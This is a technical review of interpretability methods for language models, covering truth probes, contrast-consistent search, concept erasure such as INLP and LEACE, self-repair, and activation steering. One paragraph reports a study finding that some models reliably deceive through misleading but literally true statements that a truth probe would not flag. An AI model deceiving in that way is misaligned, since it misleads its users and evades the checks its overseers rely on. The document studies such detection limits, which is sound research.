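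Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that they give each word the same tag everywhere, whereas "love" in real English is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible model for such a task is a pure memorizer, so the task is a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. Its method uses prompts to get tags from the model instead of training a separate classifier, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Control accuracy also depends on the representation, since the probe can't look up a word's tag unless the vector identifies the word.

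Researchers can adapt the idea to test for any shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't fully explain their performance.

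*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if that is right, neither a control task nor the probe's training uses the model's output.

### Properties a model never needed

A network can encode a property that was useless for its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for tense.

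For one type of model, a probe for tense was 82.8% accurate when the model had been trained on past-tense pairs alone and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. The verbs and nouns that carried the probed property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorized words can't explain the scores.

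Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% in the simplest model. That was still above 50%, and accuracy still barely depended on whether the training task needed tense.

In one experiment, a network learned to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Half of the strings had a c inserted at a random place. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate when the network's state had fewer units, while accuracy on the main task held up, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it.

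Training can leave information in a model that the model does not use. Training changes a weight when the change reduces the loss. If the later layers multiply some information by zero, deleting it earlier would not reduce the loss, so training does not push the earlier layers to delete it.

Training gave these models no reason to use tense, but a present-tense sentence might still have changed their answers in some haphazard way. Ravichander and colleagues would have had to intervene to find out. The models were small and trained for one narrow task. A large language model predicts every kind of text, so it probably has to use tense for some predictions, and perhaps truth as well. The experiments are therefore a better argument against the claim that a model used truth in giving a particular answer than against the claim that it sometimes uses truth.

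### A classifier for true and false statements

The best-known early truth probe was nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network with three hidden layers on the activations of two language models. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". For each topic, they trained the classifier on the other five and tested it on that one.

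In the best layer, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, gave about 54% accuracy. The same kind of classifier trained on vectors from BERT, an older model, also got 54%.

Testing on held-out topics guards well against a probe that learns the task itself. A classifier trained without any labelled statements about cities can't have learned from the labels which country Oranjestad is in. Azaria and Mitchell also checked for memorization by shuffling the labels, much like using a control task. The classifier then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

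There is reason to expect models to use information about whether a statement is true, because it helps them predict the text that follows. After the false statement that the sun orbits the Earth, a text is likely to go on to call it an old misconception, while after the true version it may turn to the other planets. A model that tracks truth will predict both texts better. This argument seems plausible, but it concerns the text after the statement. The classifier reads the activations at the end of the statement, when the model has already produced every word of it, so a state that arises at that point can't have caused those words.

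Azaria and Mitchell say that a model might generate a sentence that it represents as false. It generates one word at a time, and after "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. So even a perfect classifier of this kind wouldn't explain why the model generated a false statement. To explain that, researchers would need to read the activations while the model was generating the statement. The classifier was also much less accurate on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b, at 56% to 64% depending on the layer, and it classified about 70% of them as true. Using some of those statements to choose a better threshold raised accuracy to 71% in the best layer.

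### Why negation broke the early probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for the larger model LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true. The table shows its percentage accuracy on scientific facts.

| Layer | Ordinary facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, after training on the ordinary facts and on negations about companies |
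|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

The scores in the middle column are worse than guessing, so the errors were more systematic than noise. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would get a negated statement right only when it got the original wrong. The actual scores are between 18% and 50%.

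A small example shows how a probe can be perfect on ordinary statements and wrong on every negated one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations are

h = (t, t·s)

The second number represents whether the claim would be true without the "not". On ordinary statements both numbers equal t, so probes with weights (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 3) all compute 3t, and training on such statements cannot favour one over another. On negated statements their totals are 3t, −t and −3t, so the first probe is always right and the other two are always wrong.

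Real activations seem to have roughly this structure. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found one direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and another that also separates them but flips for negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe find the first direction. Later truth probes therefore do much better on negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann's numbers understate what a careful probe can do today.

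Their broader objection still applies. Among the uncontroversial statements that researchers can label, truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed. Researchers can add statements to break a particular coincidence, as with negation, but someone has to think of that coincidence first.

### Probes trained on consistency alone

Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, avoids labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turn each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" can't both be true. They record the activations for both and subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of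 being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimizes the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, which a probe could achieve by answering 0.5 to everything. The second term therefore penalizes a probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0.0001 for p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.01.

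Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

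In this last result, the misleading prompts changed the model's answers but left the probe's accuracy about the same, so something other than the decoded state must account for the change. Burns and colleagues themselves suggest that CCS can draw on different features from those the outputs use. People often take the result as a sign that CCS finds what a model really believes. That may be right, but the result makes it harder to explain the model's answers by that belief. The decoded state may be a belief that the prompt temporarily overrode, or it may never have influenced the answers, and the probe's accuracy is compatible with both.

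The loss also can't determine which end of the CCS direction means "true", because confident, consistent answers stay confident and consistent when every p is replaced with 1 − p. In their tests, Burns and colleagues took whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a score can't fall below 50%. More seriously, any property that holds of exactly one text in each pair gives a loss of zero. "A character in the story would agree" is such a property if the character has an opinion on every question, and so is "most people would say so".

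CCS therefore relies on truth being the most prominent property of this kind in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues criticized the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) draws on their criticism that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be the model's knowledge.

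A CCS probe can reach an almost perfect loss and still classify statements poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B, and their linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004 but an accuracy of only 53% to 56%. The probes had found something that reverses under negation but has almost nothing to do with truth. They used only layers near the end of the model, and an earlier layer might have given a better result, since Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did much better in the middle of Llama 2 (83%) than in its last layer (71%). Even so, the failure at the layers they tested could not be detected from the loss.

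### Truth probes since 2025

More recent work has tested how well truth probes work on new wording and new tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the presentation of true and false statements and applied several kinds of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's, in the layer that had worked best on the originals. It concludes that the separation between true and false depends on superficial resemblance to familiar text. A representation of truth that fades when the wording becomes unusual could still influence answers to ordinary questions, but it would be less general than the word "belief" suggests.

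*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025) reports that linear probes trained to tell correct from incorrect answers on different tasks had little in common and transferred badly. Adding other tasks to the training data didn't fix this, which makes it a worse result than the failure on negation for someone who hopes to find one belief state behind many kinds of behaviour.

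In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested whether CCS readings stay consistent when a statement is reversed. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, sometimes by adding "not", and used 16 models. One of their measures is high when the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. If the probe gives 0.85 to one statement and 0.88 to its opposite, with complementary values for the "No" versions, the measure is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77. If the probe gives 0.92 and 0.14 instead, the measure is 0.20.

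They also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made readings less consistent in models where they had been consistent, as expected if the probe's reading depends on negation and not just on an extra word. Models with inconsistent readings showed no such change. Models trained to follow instructions gave more stable readings, and larger models gave more accurate ones. The control is well chosen, but the pairs differ in social acceptability as well as in truth, so a probe that detected which statements a polite person would endorse could pass the same test.

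Part of the trouble may be that researchers use probes with only two classes, true and false. Such a probe has to place every statement somewhere between the two, even one about which the model has no information. The CCS loss makes this worse by pushing each reading towards 0 or 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose a probe with more than two classes.

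Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive by saying things that are misleading but not false. A truth probe could correctly classify each of those statements as true and still miss the deception. Explaining this behaviour by beliefs would require finding what the model represents its reader as concluding, which is an attributed belief.

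### The same argument in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had this dispute earlier, about brain scans. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain. Researchers train a classifier to predict what a person is looking at, such as a face or a house, from the pattern of measurements. When the classifier predicts accurately, they are tempted to say that the measured region represents faces and houses.

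De Wit and colleagues (2016), in *Is Neuroimaging Measuring Information in the Brain?*, argued that information is always information for some receiver. In a decoding study the receiver is the experimenter, and the classifier's success doesn't show whether the rest of the brain also receives the information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that a classifier can use information that the brain doesn't. They therefore reject as false what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

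One version of this objection does not apply to language models. A block of brain tissue in a scan contains a huge number of neurons, so a classifier may be working from an average that no neuron receives. A probe works from the same numbers that the next layer receives. But the next layer may not use those numbers, so de Wit and colleagues' question about the receiver also applies to models.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein still support decoding, but they think it is better evidence when researchers connect it with behaviour. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher did this in 2007 with volunteers who sorted briefly shown shapes into categories. A shape's category was decodable in early visual areas and in a later region that responds to objects, but the patterns differed between correct and incorrect trials only in the later region. Another method measures how far each image's activity pattern lies from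 the classifier's boundary. If people respond faster to images whose patterns lie further from it, the classifier has picked up something related to how they decide.

The second method would be easy to apply to truth probes by taking only true statements and checking whether the model is more likely to answer "true" when w·h is higher. All the statements have the same label, so a correlation could not arise just because the probe and the model both tend to be right. But it could still arise if well-known facts produce both high readings and confident answers, as they probably do.

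### How far better probing evidence can go

A model is more likely to use what a probe reads if the probe works on unfamiliar topics, wordings and tasks, passes control tasks, and predicts the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. These results are not proof, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss them, because each one counts against explanations under which the probe would have failed. Success on held-out topics is evidence that the probe did not just memorize its examples, and success on negated statements is evidence that it does not ignore "not". Predicting mistakes is especially useful, because a probe that only tracks the truth would fail to predict them.

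However, some other explanations predict all the same successes. The most important is that the probe reads an idle copy, one the model doesn't use to produce its answer. A language model moves information between positions and keeps earlier results available to later layers, so it may hold the same judgement in several places. Suppose the model represents a statement as true at its last word, copies this to the full stop, and later answers a question by reading only the last word. A probe on the full stop will generalize as widely as a probe on the last word and agree with every answer, including the mistakes, even though changing the state at the full stop would not affect the answers.

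Some invented numbers show how this limits the evidence. Say that, before any testing, the chance that the model uses the state is 50%, the chance that it is an idle copy is 20%, and the chance of some other explanation, such as a correlated property, is 30%. A state that the model uses passes an easy test 90% of the time, an idle copy also 90%, and the others 60%. After a pass, the probability of use is

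0.45 / (0.45 + 0.18 + 0.18) ≈ 0.56

With a much harder test that the others pass only 10% of the time, it would be

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.18 + 0.03) ≈ 0.68

That is an improvement. But even if further tests completely ruled out the other explanations, the probability would rise only to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, because the copy passes whenever the original does.

Two more possibilities are harder to quantify. The model might use the state for something other than the behaviour in question, for instance to predict whether a later sentence will contain a correction, while its answers to direct questions depend on something else. The probe's direction may also differ from the one the later layers use. Many directions can separate the same true and false statements, and they can have very different effects on the output. More statements, or more varied ones, may rule out some of these directions, but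 they can't show which one the later layers use.

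## Removing the decoded information

If a model affirms statements because it represents them as true, erasing that information from its activations while it runs should change its answers, whereas erasing a copy that the model doesn't use should have no effect. Removal can therefore distinguish two cases that probing alone can't, and it is the most direct way to carry out the counterfactual test that Harding asks for. However, it is difficult to erase all the information about one property without erasing anything else.

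### Iterative nullspace projection

Let w be the direction of a trained probe. To erase what this probe reads, we subtract from h its component along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 10 and w·w = 25. We subtract (10/25)w = 0.4 × (3, 4) from h and get h′ = (0.8, −0.6), so w·h′ = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The result is 0 for any h, so the probe gives the same output on every input.

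After a probe's direction is projected out of the activations, a new probe may still succeed along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a probe, project out its direction, and repeat on what is left until no new probe beats guessing the most common label. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds don't undo earlier ones. The method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) because the vectors h with w·h = 0 form the nullspace of the probe's weight vector w.

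The method removes only information that linear probes can decode. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to word vectors that carried gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. It uses a theorem that no linear predictor can do better than ignoring the activation if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every value of the property. Cross-entropy and similar losses are convex, so a linear predictor's average loss over the true statements is at least its loss on their average activation. If true and false statements have the same average activation, the predictor can't do better than giving one answer to everything.

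So it is enough to make the averages equal. For a property with two values, the LEACE formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [v·(h − μ) / (v·δ)] δ, with v = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average activation, δ is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in h vary together and is assumed to have an inverse. The edit measures h along v and subtracts along δ, which moves both averages to μ. It makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, of any edit of this linear kind that equalizes the averages. INLP needs many rounds because the direction a probe reads along is usually not the direction in which the averages differ.

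The guarantee is exact, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it holds over all inputs together and not within each subgroup. For example, suppose the activations are h = (t, t·s), as in the discussion of negated statements, where t is +1 for true statements and s is −1 for negated ones. If truth and negation are independent and evenly balanced, the second number averages zero for both true and false statements, so LEACE sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. No linear probe can then beat chance on the whole set, but the second number still equals t on non-negated statements. A later layer that also represents s could recover the truth of every statement by multiplying the second number by s, since t·s·s = t.

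*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that equal averages for true and false statements constrain a predictor's expected loss but not how well it ranks them. Suppose a number is 0 for every false statement, +1 for 90% of true ones and −9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, but a random true statement outranks a random false one 90% of the time.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased one property at a time from its last layer, passed the edited vectors to the part that predicts words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions, because any damage to a vector might hurt performance. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%. All figures in the table are percentages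 except the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
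| Start of phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which left almost nothing, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal. By their own criterion, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

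With the word hidden, BERT's errors also changed as one would expect if it had lost information about part of speech. Accuracy on determiners such as "a" fell from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. This is stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy alone, because general damage would not obviously make BERT predict "rotate" where the text had "and".

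The paper's best-known finding is that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal (the rank correlation across six properties was about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). But with only six properties, even a fairly strong relationship would be hard to detect, and raw accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe does. The probe for named entities was the most accurate, but it beat always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. If we rank the properties by that margin, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. The results for phrase boundaries are more convincing, because probes beat guessing by about 25 points on each boundary, yet erasing the boundaries didn't hurt BERT's predictions.

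### When removal changes nothing

Even the result for phrase boundaries shows only that BERT's last layer didn't need them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used them in earlier layers. When the word to be predicted was hidden, erasing the boundaries from some middle layers did make the model's predictions worse.

A network's output can also depend entirely on a property yet stay the same when researchers erase that property in one place. Let b be +1 or −1, and suppose the network makes two copies of it, b₁ and b₂, and outputs the sign of b₁ + b₂, or 0 if the sum is zero. The table shows what happens when b is +1.

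| Intervention | b₁ | b₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Set b₁ to zero | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Set b₂ to zero | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip b before the network copies it | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A network can store two copies of a variable b and compute its output from b alone, yet give the same output when either copy is zeroed on its own. A researcher who tested the copies one at a time would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use b.

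If both copies are in the same activation vector, INLP and LEACE remove them together, because a linear probe could read either. Copies at other tokens or layers can survive. *LEACE* erases the property at every layer to remove copies at other layers, a procedure called concept scrubbing. It works from the first layer onward, fitting the formula at each layer to activations already edited at earlier ones, because each erasure changes what later layers receive. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) similarly removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise write it back.

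Later layers can recover an erased property even when no linear probe could find it just after the erasure. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on the layers above. When the input words were unmasked, those probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than they were without the erasure. The later layers might have rebuilt the information from non-linear traces or from other words in the sentence.

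Later layers can also compensate without restoring the property. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and measured the model's score for its original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more to that score, and some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

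Removing a component can hide its effect if another component compensates. Suppose the output is x + f, where x is normally u and f is normally 0, but f becomes u if anything alters x. Setting x to 0 then leaves the output at u, even though x had produced all of it. Holding f at 0 while removing x reveals x's contribution, because the output falls to 0.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation in several model families, on ordinary text and for single attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer). The compensation was incomplete, varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes overshot. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that merely rescales the activations, dividing a vector by a measure of its size. Removing one contribution often shrinks the vector, so dividing by its smaller size amplifies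 the others.

Both groups removed the outputs of whole components rather than a probe direction, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether self-repair also occurs when features are removed. Self-repair is therefore a reason for caution when removing a truth direction doesn't change behaviour, but it hasn't been shown to explain such a result. Because the compensation is usually partial, removing a state that matters a great deal should still have some measurable effect.

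### When removal damages something else

Erasing a property can also change the output when the property has no effect on it. In the earlier network, the hidden layer holds b and c, which agree on 90% of inputs, and the output is c. INLP first finds a probe that reads b, then projects b out. But c still predicts b 90% of the time, so the next probe reads c, and INLP removes that too, which makes the output zero on every input.

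LEACE is gentler, but it can't avoid the problem. In this network the formula gives

r(b, c) = (0, c − 0.8b)

To stop linear probes from predicting b, LEACE has to remove the part of c that correlates with b. This changes the model's output even though the output depends only on c. When b is +1, the output falls from 1 to 0.2 if c is +1, and from −1 to −1.8 if c is −1. If b is truth and c is popular opinion, erasing truth would change the output of a model that affirms only what most people think.

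Removing random directions doesn't guard against this, because a random direction is usually only weakly related to c. To control for correlated properties, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property and retrained the part that predicts words. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which shows that the erasure had also removed other things. Full recovery would be harder to interpret, because the model can use the labels to predict whatever correlates with them. In the small network, for example, a retrained output that received b would match c on 90% of inputs.

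The choice of method can therefore change the conclusion. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Concept scrubbing with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it unchanged. Scrubbing with SAL, an older method, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequencies alone (2.90). The model seems to rely on part of speech, but much less than the SAL result alone would suggest.

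### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. An intervention is complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. To measure this, they train separate validation probes on data that the intervention never used. For the removal of a property with k values,

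completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] · d(P, U)

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention (P) are to a uniform distribution (U). The distance between them, d, is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the probe still gives 0.9 to singular and 0.1 to plural, d is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the probe's probabilities for another property to the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores low even though it is perfectly selective.

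One study tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72, giving a reliability of 0.83. It also made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the three measures to Llama 3 8B.

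INLP's low completeness may partly be due to how completeness is measured. English has no version of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural, so an activation without grammatical number is unlike anything in the validation probe's training data. Canby and colleagues think any removal method has this problem. It might be less serious for truth, since a model presumably processes many statements without representing them as either true or false. But if erasure also gives the model's later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, the output may change for that reason and not because the property was lost.

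### Erasing truth

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, removed truth directions from five models of the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Removing one direction at every layer and token made four of the models switch from the right answer to the wrong one on all the true statements, and the fifth on 98.6% of them. In the larger models, directions drawn from sets of up to five dimensions worked almost as well.

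Unlike ordinary probe directions, these were trained to produce this effect, so it isn't surprising that they did. Yu and colleagues trained each direction to turn "Yes" into "No" when removed from true statements and "No" into "Yes" when added to false ones. A direction that merely made the word "Yes" more likely would pass both tests. The researchers also penalized changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions, but few of those responses would depend on the word "Yes". Asking whether each statement is false would help to distinguish a direction that represents truth from one that promotes the word "Yes", because the right answer to a true statement would then be "No".

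*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It removed the direction of the true answer's token from Minerva-7B on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The model still gave the true answer on 17 of them, compared with 113 after the removal of a random direction. When it failed, it still produced the right sentence except for the name. The paper presents this as a check that the method works and not as a finding about the model, which seems right, because a model can lose the ability to produce a word without losing the belief.

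With ordinary truth probes, removing a single direction may leave most of the information in place. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran INLP on Llama 3.3 70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and examples of lying. The first five directions were orthogonal, and each classified truth well across all these domains. After removing four of them, the researchers could still find directions that worked within a single domain. If projecting out one truth direction left this model's answers unchanged, we would therefore learn very little about whether its answers depend on that information. To test whether such directions affect the model's answers, Ying and colleagues instead added them to its activations.

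## Pushing activations along the probe's direction

Ying and colleagues found that truth directions specific to one domain changed the model's answers more than directions that classified truth well in every domain. The directions that read truth most widely therefore had less control over what the model wrote. Their experiment was an example of steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs:

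h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, often a probe direction, and the number α sets the strength and sign of the push. Steering leads to a more specific prediction than erasing a property does, because it gives the model specific wrong information instead of removing information. If a model affirms statements because it represents them as true, pushing a false statement's activation towards "true" should make the model affirm it.

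### What to compare a steered run with

The push always changes the reading of the probe that supplied the vector. If v is the probe direction w, then

w·h′ + b = w·h + b + α(w·w)

In the earlier example, w was (2, −1), b was 0.5, and the activation (1, 0.5) gave a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Subtracting w once from the activation lowers the total by w·w = 5, to −3, and the probability falls to 0.05. The probability would fall by the same amount even if the model had no later layers. A changed reading is therefore no evidence that the model uses the state, so researchers have to look at the model's behaviour.

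Behaviour can change because a large push damages the computation. To check for this, researchers add random vectors of the same length as v and see whether they change the answer as often. This control is lenient because a random vector barely affects anything that the later layers use. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√4096 = 1/64. A stricter control uses a vector of the same length for some other property that the model represents, such as tense or topic.

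Researchers should also push in both directions. Pushing along a truth direction should make the model affirm more statements, and pushing the opposite way should make it deny more, whereas damage tends to lower performance either way. Trying several strengths shows whether the effect grows gradually, and whether it begins while the activations still resemble natural ones. Finally, researchers should measure behaviour other than the answer the probe learned to predict. A belief that a museum is closed should affect travel advice as well as the answer to "Is the museum closed?"

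### A board inside a game-playing network

The best early steering experiment is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

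After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% they managed on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. To edit the board, Li and colleagues changed the activation x in small steps that made the nonlinear probe report a different disc on one square:

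x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss with the edited board as its target. For a linear probe with the target "true", L is −log p and the formula becomes x′ = x + α(1 − p)w, which is ordinary steering along the probe direction. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer onwards, because later layers would otherwise take in information about the old board from earlier moves.

The edits reduced the average number of mismatches between the model's predicted moves and the legal moves on the altered board from about 2.7 to about 0.1. Flipping one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board. A vector that simply made one move more likely could not produce this pattern, so the result is strong evidence that the model uses the board state it represents.

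The linear probes failed because their training labels gave each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then read the board with over 99% accuracy, and adding a probe direction to the activations changed the predicted moves about as well as the nonlinear edits had. A disc that belongs to the player about to move is black on black's turn and white on white's. If the activations represent whose disc it is relative to the player about to move, a colour probe has to reverse its reading every turn, which a linear probe can't do. Some truth probes fail on negated statements for the same reason.

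In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labels. This makes the decoding result more general, but the evidence that a network uses the board it represents comes from the edits to Othello-GPT. That model's only task was to predict legal moves, whereas a general language model can use a fact for many purposes and has many ways to answer a question without using it.

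### Truthful attention heads

Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues applied steering to truth in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They trained a linear probe on each attention head to distinguish true from false answers to questions. They then chose the heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted those heads' activations towards "true" as the model generated text. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

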